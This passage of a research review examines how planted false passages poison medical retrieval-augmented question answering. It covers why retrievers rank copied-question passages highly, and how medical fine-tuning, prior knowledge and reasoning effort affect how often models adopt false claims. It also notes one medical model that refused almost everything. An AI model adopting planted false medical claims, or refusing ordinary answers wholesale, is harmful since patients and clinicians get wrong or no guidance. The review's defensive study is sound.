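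The most convincing explanation comes from MedCPT's training data. Jin and colleagues started with 87 million distinct PubMed queries that sought information rather than a particular author or journal. They classed 79 million as keyword queries, meaning that the query was a single word or that every article people clicked on contained the whole query word for word. They kept these queries for training the retriever but left them out when training the re-ranker because the matches were too easy. Only 18.3 million of the retriever's 255 million training pairs came from the harder, non-keyword queries.

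MedCPT therefore learned mostly from pairs in which the right article contained the query, and a planted passage that copies the question has the same form. Contriever's training pairs share text only some of the time. This difference could explain why added text did so little to protect short questions with MedCPT. This is still a conjecture, because a few keywords are not a full question and no one has repeated the attack on a version of MedCPT trained without the keyword queries. That experiment would be worth doing because, if the conjecture is right, the problem could be fixed by changing the mix of training data, without giving up on biomedical retrievers.

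### Does a medical vocabulary make things worse?

A tokeniser splits text into tokens from a fixed list, which its developers build from a body of text. A general tokeniser may break a drug name such as "naloxone" into several fragments with no medical meaning. Jin and colleagues started both of MedCPT's encoders from PubMedBERT, whose tokeniser and training text both come from PubMed, so common medical terms usually stay whole.

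Keeping medical terms as whole tokens might make the right terms in a false passage count more toward its ranking. But it also makes two drugs with similar names easier to tell apart, which should help genuine passages about the right drug rank higher.

Jin and colleagues' results suggest that vocabulary matters much less than training, at least for ordinary search. They tested PubMedBERT, which has a medical vocabulary, as a retriever before any training on search logs. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, it scored 0.010 for ranking quality on a scale from 0 to 1, while the trained MedCPT retriever scored 0.724. On questions about COVID-19, the scores were 0.059 and 0.697. The vocabulary alone doesn't group related medical texts well enough to be useful for search. These tests involved no planted text, so they don't measure how much either model would favour it.

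Another of their tests comes closer to isolating the effect of vocabulary. They ranked articles by similarity to a given article, a task where random order scores 77.8 out of 100. PubMedBERT, which has a medical tokeniser, scored 82.3. BioBERT, also trained on biomedical papers but with a general model's tokeniser, scored 86.4. MedCPT's article encoder scored 93.7. A medical tokeniser was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for telling medical articles apart. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the tokeniser's effect, because BioBERT had also learned from general text before its biomedical training.

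One worry is that models trained only on medical text place all texts close together. PubMedBERT was only slightly better than random order at separating similar articles from dissimilar ones, as one would expect if its embeddings were badly crowded. Training on clicks, which produced MedCPT, fixed much of the problem. MedCPT's embeddings may still be somewhat crowded, but its article encoder separates related articles from unrelated ones better than SPECTER, which scored 89.9.

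Few studies have directly measured how tightly medical texts cluster. Xian and colleagues report that two random batches of MedQA questions lay about 70° apart, but they don't name the retriever. If it was Contriever, a question was about as close to an unrelated exam question as to the textbook passages retrieved for it. They give no comparable figure for non-medical questions, so their result doesn't establish whether medical texts cluster unusually tightly.

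The poisoning attacks succeeded more often on average against the two retrievers with specialised vocabularies, MedCPT and SPECTER, than against Contriever, whose vocabulary is general. This fits the vocabulary hypothesis but is only weak support for it, because Contriever also differs from the other two in design and training data. MedCPT and SPECTER both take the embedding from the marker at the start of the text, and both learned from titles and abstracts. Isolating the effect of vocabulary would require training two retrievers on the same pairs with the same design, changing only the tokeniser, and then attacking both. Neither Xian and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues did this.

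The attack also works outside medicine. Xian and colleagues repeated it on questions about Australian court cases, where the planted passage reached the top two for 85% of questions with Contriever and 86% with SPECTER, averaged over five kinds of added text. Contriever was easier to attack there than on the medical questions. Legal writing also has a narrow vocabulary, so narrow vocabularies could still help the attack, but these results make it hard to attribute its success to anything specific to medicine.

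### Are medical questions easier to guess?

Xian and colleagues argue that medical queries follow standard patterns. To support this, they had GPT-4 generate 100 questions that doctors might commonly ask, based on MedMCQA. When they ran the attack on these questions with the PubMed sample, Contriever retrieved about 92% of the planted passages.

This result shows only that copying works on invented questions as well as on exam questions, because, by the team's description, the search again used the exact question copied into the planted passage. It doesn't show that a doctor would type one of the invented questions, or anything close to it. A proper test would plant passages based on the invented questions and then search with questions collected separately from doctors. It would also need non-medical questions for comparison, since customer-service or tax questions may be just as predictable.

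The 92% is also odd because the average on the real MedMCQA questions, with the same retriever and corpus, was only 63%. GPT-4 may have written longer questions than the exam's, which would have made them easier to attack with Contriever. The preprint doesn't report their length, so we can't attribute the higher rate to standard medical phrasing.

Jin and colleagues collected 87 million distinct queries from PubMed's logs over three years, which suggests far more variety than "standard patterns" implies. But most were short keyword searches, and an attacker might guess a few keywords more easily than a whole sentence. People probably write longer and more varied questions to a chatbot than to a search box, so these logs may be a poor guide to how predictable medical questions will be in a RAG system.

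## Does medical fine-tuning make a model better at resisting a false passage?

Medical fine-tuning sometimes helps a model resist a false passage, but similar training has also made a model worse at it. The most direct evidence comes from HealthContradict, a test in which models answered health questions after receiving a misleading web page. One medical model kept far more of its correct answers than its base model, while another kept fewer than its own base model. Most other comparisons have found little difference, or used text that wasn't false.

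### How a reader weighs a passage against its prior knowledge

The effect of a retrieved planted passage depends partly on how strongly the reader model already favours another answer. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured this with 1,294 questions, each paired with a document in which the correct answer had been altered. For 249 questions, the answer was a drug dose from UpToDate, a reference site for clinicians, and the study multiplied the true dose by each of ten factors between 0.1 and 10. Each model answered once without a document and once with the altered one.

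For every 10-point rise in the probability a model gave its own first answer, the rate at which it switched to the document's answer fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the type of question. Models were also less likely to adopt a wildly wrong value than a mildly wrong one. In one example, the true maximum dose was 30 mg and GPT-4o's own answer was 20 mg. It switched to 45 mg when the document gave that figure, but stayed at 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg.

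When a model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. Both models are now old. In one comparison, Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the altered one, and GPT-4o's rate fell from 58% to 38% and Claude Opus's from 29% to 24%. GPT-4 followed the document less when told to use reasonable judgement than when told to adhere strictly to the text.

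Models can assign high probabilities to wrong answers. On the dose questions, GPT-4o gave its own answers an average probability of 82% but got only 58% right. For Llama 3, the figures were 79% and 32%. Medical training might therefore make a model harder to mislead either by adding knowledge or just by making it more confident, and a model that was only more confident would also ignore correct passages. Wu and colleagues saw this trade-off when they tried a rule that kept a model's first answer if its probability ranked higher than that of the answer given with the document. The rule cut GPT-4o's errors from false documents by about two-thirds but raised its rate of wrongly ignoring a correct document from 2.1% to 8.5%.

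*Conflicts in Texts*, a survey by Liu and Roth (2025), describes earlier studies in which models relied too much on memorised facts, and others in which models favoured whichever retrieved text agreed with their memory.

Newer models still adopt false medical claims. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) used 8,627 questions from the benchmark introduced in *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026). After each question's answer options, they added one sentence that either gave invented clinical evidence for a wrong option or just asserted that the option was correct.

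| Model | Chose the false option after invented evidence | After a bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% |

These rates include questions that the model would have got wrong anyway, so they don't measure how often the false sentence misled it. But the false sentence clearly did harm, as the DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 47% to 20% with invented evidence and to 13% with a bare assertion. Prior knowledge still had some effect, since all three models chose the correct option more than 88% of the time when the added sentence supported it.

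Linzmayer and Elhadad also tested when the false sentence takes effect. They selected 40 of the DeepSeek model's reasoning traces that ended in the false answer without ever mentioning the false sentence. They cut each trace at several points, attached the first part to the same question without the false sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times. When the false sentence had offered invented evidence, the first third of a typical trace was enough to produce the false answer half the time, compared with nearly three-quarters of the trace when it had been a bare assertion. False evidence seems to affect the reasoning early, but the study did not compare these traces with ones from unaltered questions, where the model may also settle on its answer late.

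None of these models had medical fine-tuning, and a single sentence after the options differs from a passage in a list of search results. Still, the experiments suggest that a fair test of medical fine-tuning should compare a medical model with its own base model, record what each answers without a passage, and include correct passages as well as false ones.

### The HealthContradict experiment

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) meets all three requirements. It takes 81 questions, such as "Can cell phones cause cancer?", from a series of search-engine evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs. Experts had already answered each question from scientific evidence, and assessors had labelled web pages by the answer each page supported. The paper matches the pages into 920 pairs, each with one page supporting the correct answer and one supporting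 the incorrect one. No page appears twice. The pages average 2,347 words, and the longest has more than 30,000.

These are real web pages that someone wrote for human readers, and no retriever was involved. The experiment therefore tests only the generation condition.

Each model had to answer yes or no under five conditions. In the first, it had no document and was told to use its own knowledge. In the other four, it received the correct page, the incorrect page, or both pages in either order, and was told to answer from the context. The team tested three medical models alongside their base models. Two of the medical models come from Meditron3, a newer generation of Meditron. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

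| Model | No document | Correct page | Incorrect page | Correct page first, then incorrect | Incorrect page first, then correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (base) | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| Meditron3-8B (medical) | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 83.3 | 76.7 | 54.7 | 66.0 | 68.5 |
| Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B (medical) | 83.8 | 87.6 | 41.5 | 70.2 | 63.2 |
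| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (base) | 38.3 | 28.6 | 26.0 | 27.0 | 27.6 |
| BioMed-Llama-3.2-1B (medical) | 33.8 | 48.3 | 35.2 | 51.4 | 57.3 |

When given only the incorrect page, Meditron3-8B scored 23 points higher than its base model, Llama. Zhang and colleagues report misled rates of 31.9% for Meditron3-8B and 58.7% for Llama. They also report the share of all answers that changed from right to wrong, which implies lower misled rates of about 29% and 52%. They don't explain the discrepancy, but Meditron3-8B was misled much less often according to both sets of figures.

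The Qwen pair showed the opposite result. Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B scored 13 points lower than its base model when given the incorrect page. Zhang and colleagues don't report misled rates for this pair, but the accuracies imply that the medical model lost at least 50% of its correct answers and the base model at least 34%. A difference in prior knowledge can't explain the gap, because the two models were almost equally accurate without a document.

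The conditions with both pages are closer to a real attack, in which a planted passage usually appears among genuine ones. In these conditions, Meditron3-8B lost less than 3 points compared with having no document, whereas Llama lost 18 to 24. In the Qwen pair, the harm from medical training mostly disappeared. The medical model did better than the general one when the correct page came first and worse when it came second, and their averages over both orders were within a point of each other.

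### Did the medical model really resist false text?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned biomedical models are better at using correct context and at resisting incorrect context. Their results support the first claim for both of the larger pairs but the second only for Meditron3-8B, and "resisting" may not be the right word for what that model does.

Meditron3-8B was more accurate than Llama with either page, by 21 points with the correct one and 23 with the incorrect one. Swapping the correct page for the incorrect one lowered Meditron3-8B's accuracy by 30 points and Llama's by 32. If Meditron3-8B were specifically good at rejecting false text, its accuracy should have fallen much less than Llama's. In the Qwen pair, the same swap lowered the base model's accuracy by 22 points and the medical model's by 46, so medical training seems to have made that model follow the page more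 closely, whether the page was right or wrong.

Meditron3-8B was better than Llama at using correct pages, so its higher scores didn't come only from sticking to its original answers. Of the questions it got wrong without a document, it still got 38.3% wrong after receiving the correct page, compared with 66.5% for Llama. It also wasn't more confident than Llama. Llama's answers usually had probabilities close to 100% whatever page it received, while Meditron3-8B's probabilities tended to fall when the page was misleading. The link that Wu and colleagues found between confidence and resistance may hold within one model without being useful for comparing models.

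Llama's weaknesses explain part of the gap. Its accuracy fell from 77.9% to 70.0% when it received a page supporting the correct answer, so it must have had trouble using even helpful pages. Page length is a likely reason, since both Llama and Meditron3-8B did best with short pages and Meditron3-8B handled long ones better.

The prompt format may have made this worse. In the printed templates, the question comes before the page, which ends the prompt. Zhang and colleagues compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the end of the prompt and took the more probable one as the answer. If they used the templates as printed, the model had to answer a question from thousands of words earlier, immediately after the last word of a web page. A model might do badly at this for reasons that have little to do with medical knowledge or false claims.

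Llama also answered yes too often. The correct answer is no for 73.5% of the pairs, so a program that always answered no would score 73.5% in every condition, which is higher than Llama scored in any of the four conditions with documents. Meditron3-8B's scores of almost 80% with both pages are only about six points above that baseline.

Zhang and colleagues don't report how often each model answered yes, but the accuracies and macro F1 scores they report (the latter weight yes and no equally) are enough to calculate it. Without a document, Llama answered yes to about 49% of the questions and Meditron3-8B to about 26%, which is close to the true share of yes answers. When Llama received a page correctly supporting no, it answered no only about 59% of the time. Most of the misleading pages support yes, so a model that tends to answer yes will look easier to mislead than it is.

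The question about phones and cancer, whose correct answer is "no", is an example of this. Without a document, both models gave "no" a probability a little above 70%. The correct page raised this to 96% for Meditron3-8B but lowered it to 57% for Llama. With the misleading page, Meditron3-8B still answered "no", with a probability of 59%, while Llama switched to "yes", with a probability of 87%.

Macro F1 reduces the advantage of a model that guesses the more common answer. On that measure, Meditron3-8B scores 54.2 with the incorrect page and Llama scores 37.3, so Meditron3-8B's lead shrinks from 23 points in accuracy to 17. Llama's tendency to answer yes therefore probably explains some of the difference in accuracy, but a substantial gap remains.

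The instructions also make the scores hard to interpret. Because the prompt tells the model to answer from the context, a model that gives the right answer when shown an incorrect page is not following the prompt. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this condition tests whether a model follows that instruction or relies on its own knowledge. Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B's low score may therefore partly reflect better instruction-following, especially since it also used correct pages better than its base model did. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that a prompt allowing the model to use its judgement could change the comparison, but the HealthContradict experiment didn't include one.

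The two pairs are harder to compare because only one started from a model with instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out requests. Meditron3-8B was built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had this training, while Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B was built from Qwen2.5-7B, which did not. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why Meditron3-8B was the more robust of the two. They may be right, but Llama and Qwen also differ in their original training, and two pairs are too few to separate these causes.

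The 920 pairs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they cover only 81 questions. Zhang and colleagues' significance tests treat each pair as independent, although a model's prior knowledge about phones and cancer, for example, affects every pair for the question on that topic. Three of the ten most common websites in the collection appear from their names to be about phones or electromagnetic radiation, so a few questions may strongly influence the results.

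The results from the one-billion-parameter models don't help answer this question. Both models scored below 40% without a document, which is worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered yes to nearly everything when given a document. BioMed-Llama did not, which mainly explains its nine-point lead with the incorrect document.

### Other comparisons with base models

No other experiment appears to have compared medical models with their base models on false passages in as much detail. In the closest one, *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) started with 203 questions about whether one treatment produced better results than another, along with reports of the relevant medical trials. They created 809 altered questions by replacing the treatment, in both the question and the reports, with an invented word, an unrelated medical treatment,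 an ordinary object such as a bowling ball, or a poison. Models could answer that the effect was higher, lower, no different or uncertain.

Without the trial reports, models often chose "uncertain" for the altered treatments. With the reports, they mostly accepted the results, even when the treatment was an object or a poison. Even when Mo and colleagues told the models to be sceptical, swapping in a false treatment raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average for every model. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical model built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was no more sensitive to the swap than its base model.

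This is evidence against the idea that medical fine-tuning automatically makes a model resist false passages, since a bowling ball should be an easy case. But the questions ask what a set of studies found, so a model that reports the findings is partly doing what it was asked. Mo and colleagues agree that models should normally stay faithful to the text they receive and that it isn't clear when they should stop doing so.

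Of the three medical models tried, only HuatuoGPT-o1-7B could take in enough text and follow the instructions consistently. Its result may not apply to the other two.

Their questions came from an earlier benchmark, introduced in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025). It has 284 questions based on 100 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical trials. The benchmark gives each model the trials and tests whether its conclusion matches the review's. The trials were genuine, but some were weak or had conflicting results.

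None of the medical models did better than its base model, and most did worse. The general models also tended to accept the trials' findings. DeepSeek V3, the best model tested, matched the review's conclusion 92% of the time when every trial on its own pointed to that conclusion, but only 41% when none did. A planted passage that imitates a trial could mislead models for the same reason, although the benchmark didn't include any.

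Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, tested irrelevant text instead of false text. They added sentences to US licensing questions that used a medical term from a wrong answer in a non-medical sense, such as a remark that the patient's zodiac sign is Cancer. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.0% for open-weight medical models and 10.9% for comparable general models. When the added sentences described the health of someone other than the patient, accuracy fell by 9.0% and 10.6%. Neither difference between medical and general models was statistically significant.

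Two medical models with the same base, Llama-3-8B, differed in a way the averages don't show. Meerkat was significantly less distractible than the base model with both kinds of sentence. UltraMedical appeared slightly more distractible, though not significantly so. As in HealthContradict, how a model was trained seems to matter more than whether the training was medical.

Among the models that Vishwanath and colleagues tested, those that were more accurate on the original questions lost less accuracy when the extra sentences appeared. Initial accuracy accounted for about half of the variation in this loss. This fits the idea that a model with better prior knowledge is harder to confuse. But UltraMedical was more accurate than its base model on the original questions and still wasn't more robust, so accuracy gained from medical training doesn't guarantee robustness.

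More limited evidence suggests the same. *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models on the self-assessment for neurological surgeons* (2025) reports that distracting text lowered every model's accuracy on neurosurgery exam questions. It concludes that medical fine-tuning makes models more familiar with the subject but does not reliably teach them to ignore misleading information.

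False opinions from colleagues are closer to planted text. In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025) gave models false opinions in which other physicians had ruled out the correct answer. They compared Llama-3 8B with Med42 8B, its medical version. The Llama-3 models changed little and sometimes became more accurate, perhaps because the false opinion named the correct answer, which drew attention to it. Med42 was initially more accurate, but a confident tone still influenced it.

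A study can't show what medical training did to a model unless it also tests the base model. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (Manczak, Lin and colleagues, 2025), for example, tested MedGemma alongside large commercial models but not its base model, Gemma 3.

### Does medical training weaken instruction following or caution?

Some medical models are bad at following instructions, which could be mistaken for bad judgement. Polzak and colleagues counted an answer as valid only if it exactly matched one of five permitted labels. OpenBioLLM 8B, a medical model based on Llama 3, gave no valid answers, so its accuracy was zero. OpenBioLLM 70B and both sizes of HuatuoGPT-o1 gave valid answers less than 60% of the time.

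But medical training can't be the only cause, because several general models also fell below 60%, including Llama 3.0 8B, the base model for OpenBioLLM 8B. Results also depend heavily on the set-up. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B fell below 60% here, but Mo and colleagues, using a version of the same prompt, found that it followed instructions consistently.

Long documents were also a problem for some medical models. HuatuoGPT-o1-70B gained 24.8 percentage points in accuracy when Polzak and colleagues gave it only the abstracts of the trials instead of the full articles, which contain more information. In HealthContradict, by contrast, the medical model Meditron3-8B handled long pages better than its base model. Because models differ in how well they handle length, a low score with a long false document may not mean that the false content misled the model.

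We have less evidence on whether medical fine-tuning affects a model's caution. Nearly all of the models that Polzak and colleagues tested avoided the answer "uncertain effect" even when the experts had chosen it. Since both medical and general models did this, it's hard to attribute to medical fine-tuning. Mo and colleagues' results also suggest that medical training didn't make models more cautious, but they don't show that it made them less so.

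More medical knowledge wouldn't necessarily make a model more cautious. *When Helpfulness Backfires*, a study of requests for false medical information, reports that models often complied even when they had the knowledge to recognise that the request was wrong. Training a model on more medical facts doesn't directly address this tendency to comply.

The choice of training examples might explain why medical models differ so much. *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Domain-specific Data Selection* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can lose existing abilities and produce more falsehoods when instruction tuning forces it to give answers that contradict what it learned earlier. The researchers designed a filter to remove such examples. The model first answered each medical question ten times, and a second model counted how many answers agreed with the one in the training data.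 The filter favoured examples with high agreement and ten answers that were consistent with one another.

Zhong and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on the selected examples, and these models did better on medical questions than models trained on examples chosen by other methods. The gain was as much as 9.86% on a test of medical hallucination. The study didn't include false passages, so it isn't known whether the filter would lower a model's misled rate. The filter could also make it harder to add knowledge, because an example that contradicts the model may be the one that would correct a mistaken belief.

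## How do medical models compare with the strongest general-purpose models?

The strongest general-purpose models usually resist false medical statements better than the medical models tested so far, but how much better depends on what else is in the prompt. In MedMisBench, a large benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, one false statement misled Google's MedGemma about as often as it misled Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model in the test. When the prompt also contained a true statement, Gemini kept 92% of its correct answers and MedGemma kept 48%.

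A hospital choosing a model needs to know how medical models compare with the strongest general-purpose ones. But this comparison is a poor way to measure the effect of medical training, because the models also differ in size, age and general training.

### How MedMisBench works

Zhou and colleagues started with 25,726 questions from five sets: US licensing questions, Indian entrance-exam questions, harder specialist questions, Chinese questions about the stages of a patient's care, and Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test. They kept 10,932 medical questions that had a clear answer and for which a plausible false claim could support every wrong option.

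Gemini 3 Flash then wrote a true sentence for each correct answer option and a false one for each wrong option. Many of the 48,889 false sentences contain an invented numerical threshold or an invented exception to a treatment rule.

Each model answered the questions first with no added text, then with one false sentence, and then with the full set of sentences, including the true one. Zhou and colleagues put these sentences directly into the prompt, so the benchmark tests whether a model accepts false text, but not whether a retriever would find it.

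The study tested seven models, four of them at two levels of reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before answering), for 11 configurations in total. On average, one false sentence cut accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%, with a misled rate of 51.5%. With the full set, average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as with no added text, because the true sentence corrected about as many answers as the false ones spoiled. The misled rate was still 18.7%.

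The table gives percentages for each model, using the higher reasoning level for models that had two. The "targeted" column counts only the correct answers that changed to the option the false sentence supported.

| Model | Accuracy, no added text | Misled rate, one false sentence | Targeted misled rate, one false sentence | Misled rate, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3 | 36.1 | 34.4 | 4.2 |
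| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6 | 39.9 | 36.9 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.6 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.5 | 65.0 | 63.0 | 8.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 68.6 | 59.4 | 54.7 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 47.0 | 65.1 | 44.8 | 41.1 |
| MedGemma 27B | 49.7 | 65.1 | 46.0 | 52.0 |

Neither kind of prompt closely resembles an attack on a RAG system. An attacker would normally plant passages that all support the same wrong answer, and these would appear among genuine passages that may or may not settle the question. The full set is probably easier than a real attack, because its false sentences support different answers and one sentence directly supports the right one. The prompt with a single false sentence is closer to an attack in which planted passages fill all the results and nothing in the prompt contradicts them.

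### MedGemma and general models of similar size

Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.6-27B are general-purpose models of about MedGemma's size. With one false sentence, MedGemma and Qwen had the same misled rate, and Gemma 4's was about six points lower. The differences were larger with the full set, where MedGemma's misled rate of 52.0% was the highest of the 11 configurations. MedGemma's accuracy fell from 49.7% to 36.7%, even though the prompt contained a true sentence supporting the correct option. Qwen's accuracy rose from 47.0% to 49.5% under the same conditions.

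This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of medical training. Google built MedGemma from Gemma 3 and described it in 2025, while Gemma 4 dates from April 2026, so some of Gemma 4's advantage may come from a year of general progress. Gemma 3 would have been the right comparison for MedGemma, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test it.

With one false sentence, MedGemma was misled more often than Gemma 4 overall, but it switched less often to the answer that the sentence supported. It did so for 46.0% of the questions it had first answered correctly, compared with 54.7% for Gemma 4, and this targeted rate was lower for MedGemma on all four of the larger question sets. An attacker promoting a particular false answer would therefore have succeeded more often with Gemma 4. MedGemma's overall rate was higher because another 19% of its correct answers changed to some other wrong answer, compared with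 about 5% of Gemma 4's.

The false sentence may not have caused all of those other changes. To measure how often answers change by chance, Linzmayer and Elhadad took 444 questions that a small general model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, had answered correctly and asked them again several times without any false text. The model got 20.5% of the repeat answers wrong, although only 5.2% matched the option that the false sentence would have supported. Their settings allowed random variation between answers, whereas Zhou and colleagues used settings that should remove most of it. But even a harmless extra sentence can change an uncertain answer, and MedMisBench doesn't test the effect of adding one.

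Uncertain answers, including lucky guesses, inflate a misled rate, and MedGemma probably had many of them. If we assume for simplicity that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among four options, lucky guesses would make up about a third of MedGemma's correct answers but only 15% of Gemma 4's.

There may also be a problem with how these models were run. MedGemma answered only 55.7% of the licensing questions correctly with no added text, although its training included questions of this kind. MedMisBench has 3,112 of these questions, more than the 1,273 in the usual test set, so it may include some that MedGemma trained on. The much smaller DeepSeek model scored 57.9% on almost the same questions in Linzmayer and Elhadad's experiment.

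Qwen's results are odd too. It scored 39.8% on the Chinese questions, the lowest of any configuration, even though it was developed by Alibaba, a Chinese company. Low scores like these could come from answers that the scoring program couldn't read or that were cut off by the length limit, but Zhou and colleagues don't report how often either happened. If such failures were common, they would also inflate the misled rates, because an unreadable answer would presumably count as wrong. So although MedGemma did badly in this test, its 52.0% is weak evidence that medical training was the reason.

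### More knowledge doesn't always mean more resistance

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate with no added text, at 83.5% and 81.3%. With one false sentence added, Gemini's misled rate was 65.0% and GPT-5.4's was 36.1%. Nearly all of Gemini's changed answers went to the option the false sentence supported, so random changes can't explain the gap.

With the full set, Gemini's misled rate fell to 8.0%. It evidently had enough knowledge to pick out the true sentence from several that contradicted one another, but it often didn't use that knowledge to reject a false sentence when nothing else in the prompt contradicted it. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also stayed below 10% with the full set at both reasoning levels. The rate for Flash-Lite, Google's cheaper commercial model, was about 19%, so not all commercial models were good at this.

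Accuracy with no added text accounted for about 80% of the variation in misled rates across the 11 configurations when the prompt contained the full set, but only about 15% when it contained one false sentence. These shares, calculated from Zhou and colleagues' results, are rough because they cover only seven different models. Vishwanath and colleagues' figure for irrelevant sentences is about half. Prior knowledge seems to help most when the model has to choose between competing claims.

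This suggests that a strong general model in a RAG system has a large advantage over MedGemma if the retriever also returns good genuine passages. The advantage could shrink or disappear if planted passages displace the genuine ones. Gemini's 65.0% is no better than MedGemma's 65.1%, despite Gemini's much greater knowledge.

Gemini 3 Flash wrote the false sentences, which might have raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's misled rate, since a model may be more easily misled by text from its own family. To check this, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new false sentences for 600 of the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's misled rate barely changed, from 63.8% to 63.0%. They didn't test GPT-5.4 on its own sentences, so it isn't known whether its misled rate would have risen.

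A more serious objection is that some of the "false" sentences could reasonably change the answer. For example, a model might treat a local hospital rule in the prompt as part of the case. A panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers reviewed 89 questions with their false sentences. They judged that the original answer was clearly still the best in 84% of cases and that the added sentence was clearly false or irrelevant in 73%. Some answers counted as misled may therefore be defensible. This should affect all the models, but it would count most against those that treat added text as part of the question.

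The panel also rated answers to these questions from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 34 of the 89 cases (38%), the answer was wrong, relied on the false sentence and could have caused serious harm. Most of the reviewed answers were wrong, so this figure describes how bad the failures were rather than how often the models give harmful answers. It falls to 20% if both reviewers had to agree. The panel reviewed no answers from MedGemma, so there is no evidence on whether its mistakes were more or less dangerous.

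### Does longer reasoning help?

Zhou and colleagues ran the four commercial models at two levels of reasoning effort. The higher level made GPT-5.4 and Claude harder to mislead but made both Gemini models easier to mislead. The table gives the percentage at the lower level first.

| Model and reasoning levels | Accuracy, no added text | Accuracy, one false sentence | Misled rate, one false sentence | Misled rate, full set |
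|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, none → medium | 74.9 → 81.3 | 47.8 → 53.0 | 39.6 → 36.1 | 8.0 → 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low → medium | 70.3 → 75.6 | 43.2 → 47.5 | 42.6 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 6.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low → high | 83.1 → 83.5 | 32.6 → 29.9 | 61.7 → 65.0 | 6.9 → 8.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, minimal → medium | 71.0 → 77.6 | 47.4 → 37.2 | 37.5 → 54.0 | 18.9 → 19.2 |

Flash-Lite changed the most. With longer reasoning, it got more questions right on its own, but its accuracy with one false sentence in the prompt fell by about ten points. Longer reasoning may have added some shaky correct answers that were easy to overturn, but the drop in accuracy means this can't fully explain the higher misled rate.

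Zhou and colleagues conclude that more deliberation can make models in some families worse at rejecting false premises that sound like rules. Longer reasoning might give a model more steps to build an argument on the false sentence. That would fit Linzmayer and Elhadad's finding that invented evidence affects a model's reasoning early, but they studied a different model, and neither team examined Gemini's reasoning for this effect.

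With the full set, by contrast, longer reasoning almost halved GPT-5.4's misled rate but made little difference to Flash-Lite's. A developer therefore can't assume that a higher reasoning setting will make a medical RAG system safer, and has to test the particular model. MedMisBench doesn't show whether longer reasoning helps medical models, because Zhou and colleagues ran MedGemma in only one configuration.

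### A comparison using hospital notes and social media

Omar, Sorin and colleagues compared a wider range of medical and general models in *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation* (The Lancet Digital Health, 2026). According to *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a summary from Mount Sinai, the lead researchers' institution, they tested the models on real hospital discharge notes with one invented recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short clinical cases that physicians had written and checked. As in MedMisBench, the false text went directly into the prompt, without a retriever.

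However, the models in this study were asked to look for mistakes, whereas a model in a RAG system usually has to answer a question and may not be told to check its sources. According to Science-Based Medicine, a website that examines medical claims, the basic prompt asked the model to review a recommendation and say whether anything in it was medically incorrect. Other prompts added one of ten kinds of faulty argument.

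Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements*, an article for the German technology site heise, that the study covered 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts, but Mount Sinai reports nine leading models and more than a million prompts.

GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, accepted 10.6% of the false statements, and Dennstädt describes it as the most robust model overall. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the highest rate was 63.6%. Gemma-3-4b-it, a very small general-purpose model, had a rate of about that size. Science-Based Medicine says gpt-oss-20B, a medium-sized general-purpose model, was the hardest to mislead in practice.

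Reports disagree about how consistently the medical models did worse than general models. A Lancet commentary in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation* says they performed "consistently worse". Science-Based Medicine says they did worse "often", and Dennstädt writes only that some did significantly worse. None of these accounts gives full results for the medical models or compares each one with its base model.

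One medical model, MediPhi, accepted none of the false statements, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. All the prompts contained false medical information, according to the Lancet commentary, so a model that called every statement false would get a perfect score. A low acceptance rate could therefore reflect either good medical judgement or a tendency to reject any medical claim. A fair test would also include true recommendations and count how often each model rejected them.

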